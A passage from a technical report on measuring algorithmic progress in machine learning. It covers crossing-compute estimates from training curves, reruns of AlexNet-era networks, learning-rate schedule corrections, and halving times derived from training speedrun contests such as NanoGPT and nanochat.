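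Rounding in the shares matters much less than errors in the compute totals. If "around 20%" means 15% to 25%, the gain over Seq2Seq is between 48-fold and 81-fold, and the halving time is between 5.7 and 6.4 months. A threefold error in either compute total would put the halving time between 4.8 and 8.3 months. For example, using Epoch AI's lower count for the big Transformer in the GNMT comparison would raise the ninefold gain to 29-fold, though that would mix two ways of counting. An error range for a crossing should therefore cover the total compute as well as the reading of the curve.

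### Dorner's study of sample efficiency

Dorner read training curves from across the field of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, for example by playing a game or controlling a simulated robot. Each interaction with the game or simulator gives the network one sample to learn from. Dorner defined sample efficiency as one divided by the number of samples needed to reach a given score, and took that number from the point where a published training curve first reached the score. Dorner interpolated where a plot was too coarse.

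Dorner then treated each publication as a measurement of the best sample efficiency achieved by its date and fitted an exponential trend to these measurements. Doubling sample efficiency halves the number of samples needed, so the doubling times below are also halving times for samples, though not for compute.

| Tasks | Target scores | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games (median score relative to humans) | The scores of four older programs: DQN, Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51 | 11, 10, 15 and 18 months |
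| Five simulated robots, with the simulator's exact state as input | Two per robot, such as 1,000 and 3,000 for Walker2D | 5 to 24 months, 11 on average |
| Four simulated control tasks, with images as input | 400, 600 and 800 out of 1,000 | 4 to 9 months, 5 on average |

A program's final score could be a poor guide to its place in these trends. LASER, a 2019 Atari program, scored well after 200 million frames of play, but its curve was unusually straight, so it did not reach the lower targets especially quickly.

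Several plots were unusable because they had too little detail near zero to show an early crossing or because the vertical axis cut off the target. Dorner warns that some of these results might have set new records, so leaving them out could make progress look slower. A plot that hides an early crossing near zero still gives an upper limit on the samples needed, and researchers can report that limit instead of dropping the result.

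Other plots had unclear axes. One axis was in "iterations" and another in "learner steps", and it was unclear how many samples either contained. In a third plot, the distance from 0 to 0.5 on the axis differed from the distance from 0.5 to 1. Dorner excluded all three. For another program, SUNRISE, Dorner assumed that one axis was in thousands, as in the same paper's other plots, because otherwise the result would have been orders of magnitude better than anything before it. Even when curves are read correctly, results for the same program can differ between papers. Two papers showed such different results for PlaNet that Dorner judged them incompatible.

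A single reading that is too good can distort a trend built on records, because it can hold the record for years. For the C51 target, the measured record changed only once in three years. Dorner's main method gave a doubling time of 18 months for this target, while fitting only the dates when the record changed gave 1.2 months, and treating the record as a continuous line up to August 2020 gave 43 months.

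Sample counts don't measure compute either, because a program can learn more from each sample by updating its network more often, which takes extra operations. Researchers who retuned an Atari program called Rainbow to learn from little data improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold, and Dorner cites one such study in which the compute per sample rose 32-fold. With that increase, using a tenth of the samples would still roughly triple the total compute. Dorner found that the extra compute was usually much smaller than this, but the doubling times for sample efficiency still don't show how quickly the compute needed to reach a target score halves.

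### Released checkpoints

A few developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. Anyone can score these on any benchmark, using the same code for the old and the new model, which avoids misreading a plot or guessing how it was smoothed. The precision of the crossing point is limited by the spacing between checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used checkpoints from the Olmo family of open language models. It had one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but for a model with 7 billion it used 20 to cover about 1.4 million steps, or roughly one every 74,000. With that wider spacing, the estimate for a crossing at step 1.2 million would be off by about 6% at most, but a crossing at step 100,000 would be poorly located.

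*How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well language models write how-to instructions, reports scores that can be used to estimate a crossing point. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model scored 7.66 after 371,000 steps of pretraining and 8.39 after 557,000. For a target of 8.0, the crossing is between 40% and 60% of the way through the model's 928,646 pretraining steps. A straight line between the two scores puts it at about 458,000 steps, which gives an overshoot factor of about 2 within pretraining. The crossing is harder to place for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. Its score fell slightly, from 1.51 to 1.49, between steps 1,140,000 and 1,530,000, so a target of 1.5 has more than one plausible crossing.

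A training run isn't always one smooth curve. In the same table, the larger model scored 10.43 at the end of pretraining and 22.29 after the next stage, midtraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes midtraining for the newer Olmo 3 models as a short stage on 100 billion tokens from a separate, higher-quality pool that includes mathematics, code and question-answering text. A target of 15 would fall inside Olmo 2's midtraining, where the table has no checkpoints, and extending the pretraining curve would put the crossing far too late. The jump also comes from a change of data, so the compute at the crossing is weak evidence of what the pretraining recipe could have reached on its own.

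Developers can also make the comparison themselves. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a new 7-billion-parameter model with Olmo 3 7B, trained with nearly the same settings. The new model reached the same loss on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 49% fewer. Compute per token is about the same for both models, so these are gains in compute efficiency of about 1.5-fold and 2-fold. The models come from one project and appeared only months apart, so they can't be used to estimate a halving time. But they show how much the crossing point can depend on the metric, even when the architecture is nearly the only difference.

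## Rerunning a model and stopping at the target

When no published curve is suitable, researchers can train the model again. They can then score the old and new models with the same code, as often as they like, and do their own count of the operations. This requires a training run for every model, and a rerun can differ from the original in ways that change how much compute the model needs to reach the target.

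### The AlexNet study

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study established this method. They trained AlexNet and 14 later image networks and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet. Most of the code came from PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks that includes well-known models and suggested training settings. For MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families of small networks that need little compute, they used other open-source versions.

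The researchers trained every network for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, in batches of 256. The starting learning rate was 0.1, or 0.01 for older networks such as GoogLeNet that lack the rescaling layers of later ones. They did little tuning, but they tested three starting rates and three sizes of total rate reduction on ResNet-18, and the suggested values did best. They counted each network's compute up to the point where it first reached the score of their own AlexNet, although the runs continued to epoch 90.

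"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" did not retrain EfficientNet-b0, the newest network in its comparison, and instead used a run by the network's developers with a shortened warmup. The network reached the target at epoch 4, when the usual five-epoch warmup would still have been raising the learning rate.

| Network | Year | Epochs to AlexNet's score | Operations per image (billions) | Compute to the target (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
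|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3× |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 119 | 2.2× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44× |

The 44-fold gain combines two savings. EfficientNet-b0 needed about 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many operations per image.

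Hernandez and Brown measured the trend using only networks that reached the target with less compute than any earlier network. This excluded ResNet-50, which needed about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet. The least compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which they report as a halving time of 16 months.

The result depends heavily on how many epochs the earliest and latest models, AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, were trained for. If EfficientNet-b0 had taken 8 epochs instead of 4, it would have used more compute than ShuffleNet v2, and the total gain would have stayed at 25-fold. AlexNet barely improved after epoch 62, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its run had ended there.

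The paper's appendix labels its compute column in teraflop/s-days, but the figures are really in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the 266.1 listed for AlexNet would mean 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Multiplying 0.77 billion operations per image by 1.28 million images, 90 epochs and a factor of 3 for the backward pass gives 2.66 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI's own table confirms this, with 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0. The error affects absolute numbers but not ratios, because the label is wrong by the same factor in every row.

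Absolute figures matter when someone combines two studies. Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, and dividing that by the 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for EfficientNet-b0 would give a 78-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

OpenAI's table also gives a reduction factor that doesn't match its own compute figures. For a second target, ResNet-50's own score, it lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23, but it gives a reduction factor of 10. The 0.75 probably leaves out the factor of 3. EfficientNet-b1 needs about 0.7 billion operations per image and took 71 epochs, which comes to 2.2 teraflop/s-days with the factor and 0.74 without it. With 2.2, the reduction factor would be about 8.

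### Why many models crossed at epoch 31

At first, many models matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31 because Hernandez and Brown had kept the learning rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold.

*AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares training to travel along a river valley. Useful progress happens along the flat floor, while large updates bounce the parameters between the steep walls. A network can therefore be far along the valley and still score poorly until the learning rate drops.

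Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts in learning rate with a smooth, thousandfold decline for every network except AlexNet. Spread evenly over 90 epochs, that decline lowers the rate by about 7% per epoch and halves it by epoch 9. Final scores hardly changed, but measured efficiency often improved two- to fourfold.

For some networks, the learning rate schedule determines whether we measure any progress. If ResNet-50 had first reached the target at epoch 31, it would have used 1.7 times as much compute as AlexNet. With the smooth schedule, it reached the target at epoch 8 and used less than half as much compute as AlexNet.

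The smooth schedule was still built for 90 epochs. If the learning rate fell evenly, it was at more than half its starting value when ResNet-50 reached the target, while a run planned to end there would have brought it close to zero. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to speed up training, gives a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study that a shortened run with a cosine schedule has to complete at least 80% of the schedule or its accuracy suffers. ResNet-50 had completed 9%. This run needed 8 epochs to reach the target, and a run planned for the target would probably have needed fewer.

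### Rescaling the schedule

The most direct remedy is to shrink the learning-rate schedule to fit a shorter run. *Budgeted Training* (Li, Yumer and Ramanan, 2019) does this by making the learning rate a function of progress, the current step divided by the total number of steps. A schedule that drops the rate at epochs 30 and 60 of a 90-epoch run then drops it at epochs 3 and 6 of a 9-epoch run.

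They compared this with simply stopping a long run early. The network was ResNet-18, the dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and the full run lasted 200 epochs with one tenfold drop in the learning rate at the halfway point:

| Epochs | Accuracy when the 200-epoch run stops early | Accuracy when the schedule is rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 86.6% |
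| 20 | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 87.5% | 93.9% |
| 200 | 94.3% | (same run) |

Suppose the target is 90%. The long run hasn't reached it by epoch 100, so it crosses only after the drop. A rescaled run reaches 90% within 20 epochs. Estimating the compute from the long run would therefore give more than five times the amount needed.

A smooth schedule reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues also tested a schedule that lowers the learning rate by 1% per epoch. The long run with this schedule passed 90% somewhere between epochs 50 and 100, while a rescaled 20-epoch run scored 89.96%, so the overstatement is still between about 2.5-fold and fivefold.

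The shape of the schedule matters too, especially in short runs. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared a rescaled step schedule with a linear one, which lowers the rate in a straight line to zero at the end of the run. The scores are top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right:

| Epochs | Step schedule | Linear schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 57.3% |
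| 10 | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| 25 | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| 100 | 69.3% | 69.3% |

These results allow a rough check on the AlexNet study, because the network is again ResNet-18. PyTorch's AlexNet has a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% and a top-1 accuracy of about 56.5%. With the linear schedule, ResNet-18 passed that top-1 accuracy in a 5-epoch run, while in Hernandez and Brown's 90-epoch run it took 15 epochs to match AlexNet. If the two setups are otherwise comparable, planning the run for the target cuts the compute by a factor of three and raises ResNet-18's gain over AlexNet from 2.7-fold to about eightfold. With the step schedule, a 5-epoch run would have missed the target by almost five points.

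Linear schedules also make the crossing easier to score. The best model in a run appeared, on average, 98.6% of the way through, compared with 81% for runs with a constant learning rate, where its position varied widely. Researchers can therefore score only the last few epochs, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky score to count as a crossing. But each run gives the result for only one training length, so finding the length that just reaches the target takes several runs from scratch.

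### Branching a short decay from checkpoints

A cheaper approach reuses the early part of training. The learning rate rises during a warmup, stays constant for most of the run, and falls to zero in a short final phase. Researchers call this schedule warmup-stable-decay, or constant rate with cooldown. Because nothing in the constant phase depends on when the run will end, one long constant-rate run can serve many different lengths:

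1. Train at a constant rate and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Start a copy from each checkpoint and lower its rate to zero over a short phase.
3. Score each copy at the end of its own decay.
4. Count the compute up to the checkpoint plus the compute of that copy's decay.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* tested how well these branches match ordinary runs. For a language model with 210 million parameters, a constant learning rate followed by a linear decay over the last 20% of steps almost exactly matched the best cosine run at several training lengths. Making the decay longer than about 20% brought little benefit. A decay that starts steeply and then flattens out consistently did better than a linear one.

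The decay can take up a smaller share of a longer run. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay of 10,000 steps (5%) nearly matched a cosine schedule. In shorter runs of a model with 124 million parameters, the decay had to take up 10% to 20% of the run to beat cosine. If the decay is too short, the score will be too low and the study will overestimate the compute needed to reach the target, so it should check whether doubling the decay length changes the result.

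The Chinchilla study trained each model size for several different lengths, so branching would have saved compute. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* estimates the saving by assuming four lengths of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate decayed over the last 10% of each. Four separate runs would process 70 tokens per parameter. With branches, a single constant-rate run processes 22.5 tokens per parameter and the four decays add 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, for a total of 29.5. Across all the models, this lowers the estimated compute from 5.59 × 10²³ to 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP. That total is the compute used by the whole experiment, which is different from crossing compute. If the branch that ends at 15 tokens per parameter is the first to reach the target, the crossing is at 15, whatever the other branches used.

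The best constant rate for this schedule was about half the best peak rate for cosine, so a researcher converting an old recipe should retune the rate. The best decay can also depend on the metric. Lowering the rate to zero, instead of to a tenth of its peak, improved the loss of cosine runs. But in a test with a billion-parameter model, it slightly lowered the combined benchmark score, from 46.26 to 45.88. In the largest test, with 8 billion parameters, the schedule again matched cosine, but the runs lasted only 20,000 steps.

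### Cyclic schedules

A third method gets several points from a single run by repeatedly lowering and raising the learning rate. Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, proposed moving the rate back and forth between two bounds, mainly to avoid searching for the best rate. Portes, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates*, used cycles to measure efficiency. At the end of each cycle, the rate is low and the parameters have settled, so the score then estimates what a complete run of that length would reach.

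In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet for 512 epochs. After 8 epochs of warmup, the learning rate went through six cosine cycles of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 epochs, which ended at epochs 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. Separate runs of those six lengths would take 1,008 epochs, so the cyclic run used about half as many. Its scores were within 0.084 percentage points of the separate runs' scores on average.

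The match was less close for some training methods. With label smoothing, which softens the right answers the network learns from, the cyclic scores were 0.44 points too low on average. With MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, they were 0.39 points too low. Cycles of constant length did not reproduce the curve at all.

A half-point error matters more where accuracy is rising slowly. Li and colleagues' ImageNet results give a rough idea of the effect, although their network was the smaller ResNet-18. Accuracy rose by about 5 points between 5 and 10 epochs, so a half-point error in that range changes the compute needed to reach the target by about 7%. Between 50 and 100 epochs, accuracy rose by only 1.15 points, and the same error changes the compute needed by about 35%.

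Cyclic schedules are therefore most accurate for low targets, but the schedule in this experiment has its first point at epoch 16, which is too late to measure them. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, ResNet-50 had already matched AlexNet after 8 epochs. Measuring when it reached that score would require first cycles much shorter than the 5-epoch cycles that Portes and colleagues also tried.

In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, however, a cyclic schedule with restarts did worse than a linear one at every budget. The studies may disagree partly because Portes and colleagues counted only the ends of cycles, while a comparison at every budget also includes points in the middle of a cycle, when the learning rate is high. Their results also hold mainly for convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition, and they left language models to later work.

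### Schedule-free optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured errors into parameter updates. Defazio and colleagues introduced a type in 2024 that needs no planned decay, so it doesn't matter when the run ends. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the training program keeps a fast-moving copy of the parameters and an average of all the positions that copy has passed through. At each step, it measures the error at a point between the two:

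measuring point = (1 − β) × fast copy + β × average

The program then moves the fast copy and adds its new position to the average, which is the model that researchers score. The setting β determines how close the measuring point is to the average. Averaging cancels much of the jitter that a decay would otherwise remove, so the model is usable at any step, and the training curve should lie close to the scaling curve.

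A schedule-free version of AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, won the 2024 AlgoPerf competition's track for methods that tune themselves. Other tests have been less favorable. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* compared it with a constant rate and decay on the 210-million-parameter model. With one choice of momentum settings, which control how much each update depends on earlier ones, the schedule-free run did much worse, and its loss rose toward the end. With another choice it did very well, but the decay still matched or beat it. The best settings may also depend on the length of the run, which would bring back part of the problem the method is meant to solve. Kim and colleagues report that the AdamW version performs poorly with the large batches typical of language-model training.

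Their own method, AMUSE, applies the same idea to Muon, a newer optimizer that several large language models now use. It starts with a small β, so that the network can learn quickly, and gradually moves the measuring point toward the average. The comparison with Muon measures crossing compute. The target was Muon's final score after a cosine schedule that ended at the last step. AMUSE reached it in 1.51 times fewer steps on a language model with 720 million parameters (about 10,600 steps instead of 16,000), 1.34 times fewer with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 2.57 times fewer when fine-tuning an already trained image model. The time per step was similar for the two methods. Neither had the overshoot problem, since Muon's schedule ended at the target and AMUSE had no schedule to cut short.

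Kim and colleagues also ran a test that works for any training curve. From several points in a run, they started a short learning-rate decay and checked whether the loss fell. It barely moved with AMUSE but fell sharply with Muon at a constant learning rate, which showed that the original Muon curve had understated the model's progress. If a short decay near the crossing noticeably improves the score, the compute recorded at the crossing is higher than the model needed to reach the target.

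A researcher who wants to keep the original cosine schedule can average the model's parameters over recent training steps. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, averaging over windows of 500 steps or more brought the losses in the middle of a long cosine run close to the best losses of shorter cosine runs. Averaging needs no extra training, so it uses the least compute of these corrections. It also helped a run with a constant learning rate, but did not fully match the results of decaying the learning rate.

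### Modern improvements in old models

All these remedies assume that the rerun is a faithful copy of the original model. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded reimplementations from their dataset because they found the reported scores unreliable and argued that new versions of old networks may benefit from better software, such as the libraries that run a network's operations on graphics chips. Such improvements make an old model look more efficient than it was, and so make later progress look slower. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one reason why their nine-month halving time is shorter than the 16 months from the AlexNet study.

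The software argument barely applies to a study that counts FLOP, because a faster library shortens training without changing the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that they don't count gains from better use of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from each network's architecture, dataset size and number of epochs, so their estimates don't capture faster libraries either.

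Changes to the training recipe are a bigger concern because they affect how much a network learns from each operation. Hernandez and Brown believe their version of AlexNet used a better way of choosing the initial parameters than the original, and they list this as a reason 44-fold may be an underestimate. Badly scaled initial values can make signals grow or fade as they pass through the layers. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* describes a standard rule for avoiding this that dates from 2015, three years after AlexNet.

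AlexNet's run would have lasted 90 epochs with any initial values, so better ones could only have raised its final score, and with it the target. Near that score, Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained about 5 points with each doubling of epochs. At that rate, even if better initial values raised the target by 2 points, a later network would need only about 30% more compute to reach it. The effect would be much larger for the original AlexNet, which improves so slowly at the end of its run that it might take several times longer to reach the new target, or never reach it.

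The later networks in the study were also at a disadvantage, because Hernandez and Brown did not tune them for AlexNet's score. Some didn't reach their published scores under the common recipe. MobileNet v2 reached a top-1 accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 72.0% in its original paper, and the first ShuffleNet reached 64.6% instead of 67.6%. Both original papers scored single crops, as the reruns did, so the scoring procedure doesn't explain the gaps.

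Going back to the original runs would not remove this handicap. Their developers tuned them for the highest final score, so they also reach a low target late. Nobody can change the schedule of a finished run, but a rerun can use a different one. Improving the old model and undertuning the new ones both make progress look slower, so the two biases add up. Undertuning seems to be the larger bias. Smoothing the schedule alone changed measured efficiency two- to fourfold, and rescaling it might have added another factor of three for ResNet-18.

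Rerunning an old model with modern improvements can also put progress in the wrong year. Hernandez and Brown trained GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, with the smooth schedule from their own study. If it had reached the target at epoch 31, as many networks did before the schedule change, its gain over AlexNet would have been 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold. They date the whole 4.3-fold gain to 2014 in their trend, which can make early progress look too fast and later progress too slow. The 44-fold total isn't affected because it depends only on AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0.

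A study can measure the effect directly by training the baseline twice, once with the original paper's settings and once with the modern defaults, and reporting both results. For future models, Hernandez and Brown suggest that researchers publish their learning curves along with their training compute.

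## Runs designed to end at the target

The third method is to plan a run that ends at the target score. Its total compute is then about equal to its crossing compute, so the overshoot factor is close to 1.

Most runs designed to end at the target come from contests in which every entry trains to the same score and the fastest or cheapest wins. Training past the target takes extra time, so entrants avoid it. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), by a team from a Yale class, describes a typical improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The team added an adjustable gate to the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The gate improved learning slightly, which let the team shorten the run by 30 training steps. The record fell by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

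### Targets and acceptance rules

The main contests differ in what entrants may change, what the organizers count and how sure they need to be that an entry reached the target:

| Contest | Target | Measure | Runs required | Rule for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DawnBench | 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Hours or dollars, on any hardware | 1 | The run reaches the target |
| MLPerf Training | One per task | Minutes, on any hardware | 3 to 40, depending on the task | Drop the fastest and slowest runs, average the rest |
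| AlgoPerf | One per task, from a tuned baseline | Seconds, on identical hardware | 5 repeats | Median time, with a failed repeat counted as infinite |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss of 3.28 on held-out web text | Seconds, on eight Nvidia H100 chips | As many as the test needs | Mean loss at or below 3.28, with p < 0.01 |
| nanochat | Above GPT-2's score on 22 benchmarks | Hours, on eight H100 chips | None stated | The score exceeds GPT-2's |

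DawnBench, which Stanford researchers started in 2017, let entrants choose the network, the training method and the chips. Entrants needed only one successful run, which is a weak rule because some entries failed one or two of the five reruns by Coleman and colleagues. The dollar cost of reaching the target score fell 184-fold in under a year, a halving time of less than 1.6 months. The FLOP needed for the same score fell tenfold over four years, a halving time of 14 months.

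MLPerf Training began in 2018 and is still running. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* describes its two divisions. Entrants in the closed division must use the same model and optimizer as a reference program, while those in the open division can use any machine-learning approach that reaches the target. Mattson (2020) gives the rule for averaging results over several runs, which is needed because the number of epochs a run takes is partly random. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* lists a minimum of three runs for a large language model, five for image classification, ten for speech recognition and 40 for outlining objects in medical scans. MLCommons estimates that the averaged results still vary by very roughly 2.5% either way for image tasks and 5% for the others.

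Closed division results are a poor measure of algorithmic progress. If a run reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference program did with the same settings, the organizers normalize the result to the expected number of epochs. For example, a run that took 9 epochs instead of 10 would have about 11% added to its time. This removes the advantage of a lucky run, but it also keeps the amount of computation nearly fixed, so times fall mainly because of better chips, better software or more chips. Adding chips can raise the compute used, because entrants then often use larger batches, which may need more epochs.

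The MLPerf tasks also change too often to show long-term trends. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes a new text-to-image test built on Flux.1, a model with 11.9 billion parameters. It replaces a test built on the much smaller Stable Diffusion v2, which the suite had used since 2023.

AlgoPerf comes closest of these contests to measuring compute. The organizers fix the network, the data and the hardware, so an entrant can change only the training algorithm. A shorter time therefore means that the optimizer took fewer steps or did less extra arithmetic per step. The benchmark's targets come from heavily tuned baselines.

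### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun started in 2024 from Andrej Karpathy's program for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That version has 124 million parameters, and Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens of text and 45 minutes on eight H100 chips to train it. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a February 2025 copy of the contest's repository page, defines the target as an average loss of at most 3.28 nats per token on the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. This is equivalent to a geometric mean probability of at least about 3.8% for the correct next token.

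Entrants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and nearly everything else, but not the streams of training and validation tokens. A run from January 2025 took 2.77 minutes, faster than any record at the time, by splitting the text into tokens differently, so this rule excluded it.

Loss varies between runs, so each submission needs enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that its mean loss is no higher than 3.28. A one-sided t-test does this with

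t = (3.28 − mean loss) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.0015. Five runs with a mean of 3.278 give t = 3.0 and p ≈ 0.02, which isn't enough, but ten runs with the same mean give t = 4.2 and p ≈ 0.001, which is enough. The entrant could also stay with five runs and train slightly longer, until the mean reaches 3.277. A margin of 0.003 in loss adds less than 3% to the compute, even if loss falls by 0.08 per doubling of compute, the rate that the refitted Chinchilla formula gives for a larger model.

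The rule was looser at first. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, a copy of a related project from November 2024, includes the contest's earlier rules, which only suggested 3.278 as a "tasteful" loss to aim for. A stricter test can still change a result by about 1%. On a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds, the contest accepted one entry at 3,250 steps, but the AI company Prime Intellect got 3,290 for the same entry using its own test.

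The NanoGPT speedrun record has fallen from 45 minutes to under 7 seconds, but very unevenly. Entrants got it below 3 minutes in eight months. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, when a run of small improvements began that brought it to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. It reached about 86 seconds by March 2026 and 81.2 seconds in May. In October 2026, Brunborg cut it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026).

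Brunborg used the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For many short sequences of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often come next. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints greatly reduce the loss wherever text repeats. On some passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 for the record model. Most of the gain, however, came from ordinary phrases.

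This shortens training so much because low loss on some tokens allows higher loss on the rest. In a hypothetical case where hints cut the loss on a tenth of the tokens from the target of 3.28 to 0.28, the model can average 3.61 on the others and still meet the target.

### Time to GPT-2

A second contest, which Karpathy started in January 2026 as part of the nanochat project, uses the largest GPT-2, with about 1.6 billion parameters, as the model to beat. nanochat's *Leaderboard* sets the target at 0.256525, GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. An entry has to beat this score in less time than the current record.

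nanochat's table starts at 3.04 hours on January 29, 2026, followed by 2.91 hours on February 2 and 2.76 hours on February 5. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), an AI-written log of someone's training run, gives the record as 1.65 hours in early June.

New entries don't have to pass a significance test, although CORE can be noisy, according to nanochat. Among the early records, the February 5 model scored higher on CORE than the February 2 model (0.2602 against 0.2578) but predicted held-out text slightly worse. A small difference in CORE therefore can't show which recipe was better, and a slightly undertrained model could qualify with a lucky score.

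### Halving times from dated records

With two dated records, the halving-time formula needs only the ratio of the times. The results for the NanoGPT speedrun depend almost entirely on which two records go in:

| First record | Second record | Speedup | Months between | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes, May 2024 | 3.0 minutes, February 2025 | 15× | 8.2 | 2.1 months |
| 3.0 minutes, February 2025 | 81.2 seconds, May 2026 | 2.2× | 15.8 | 14 months |
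| 81.2 seconds, May 2026 | 6.7 seconds, October 2026 | 12× | 5.1 | 1.4 months |
| 45 minutes, May 2024 | 6.7 seconds, October 2026 | 403× | 29 | 3.4 months |

There were 8.7 halvings over the whole period, and 3.3 of them came from the last two records, both of which used tables of token sequences. The 3.4-month halving time therefore depends partly on when someone thought of using a large lookup table, and extending it into 2027 isn't justified without some reason to expect another idea with as large an effect.

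The nanochat records are even less suitable. The first and third, set a week apart, give a halving time of 50 days. The drop from 3.04 to 1.65 hours gives a halving time of at most 4.7 months, because the later record may date from before June. A seven-year comparison gives a steadier estimate. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training a GPT-2-level model cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, so the cost halved about every nine months.

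### Tuned entries and an untuned baseline

Measuring a newer model's compute at the point where its long run crosses the target favors the older model. A contest favors the newer models instead, because entrants choose every setting to reach a loss of 3.28 quickly, while the baseline was a plain reproduction of a 2019 recipe. The baseline finished at a loss slightly above 3.28. The second record, nine days later, cut the time by 30% with a better learning rate and a newer way of encoding each token's position.

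METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much of the later progress came from catching up with existing work. A METR researcher, helped by an AI model, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by the source of each record's main idea. Ideas imported directly from existing papers or software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas gave a threefold speedup, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave a 1.6-fold speedup. These multiply to a total of about 31-fold.

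The full 31-fold gain over 22 months corresponds to a halving time of 4.4 months. The halving time rises to about 10 months if the imported ideas are left out, on the grounds that a well-tuned baseline could have used them from the start. That correction is probably too large, because some of the imported ideas were new. FlexAttention, a software tool for attention and one of the biggest imports, had only just come out when an entrant adopted it.

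*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* handles the same problem by dating the baseline to 2019, when its recipe was current, instead of 2024, when Karpathy ran it. Spreading a gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years to 2026 gives 1.6-fold per year, or a halving time of about 17 months. With the 2024 date, the same records give a halving time of 4 months.

### Whether the recipes carry over

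The best evidence that speedrun improvements carry over to larger models comes from scaling up the speedrun itself. Its organizers used the October 18, 2024 recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, for $233, while Karpathy's reproduction cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The small model's record had improved about 3.4- to 3.8-fold by then, so most of the improvement carried over to a model 12 times larger and to a different metric.

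*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* likewise found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly larger for the small model. On a second track of the speedrun, which trains a 350-million-parameter model to a target loss of 2.92, most of the progress came from reusing ideas from the small track.

Individual ideas from the speedrun have been used in other training runs. Entrants introduced the Muon optimizer in October 2024, and METR notes that developers later used it to train two much larger models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Many of the methods in nanochat, which uses different data and a different target, also started in the speedrun.

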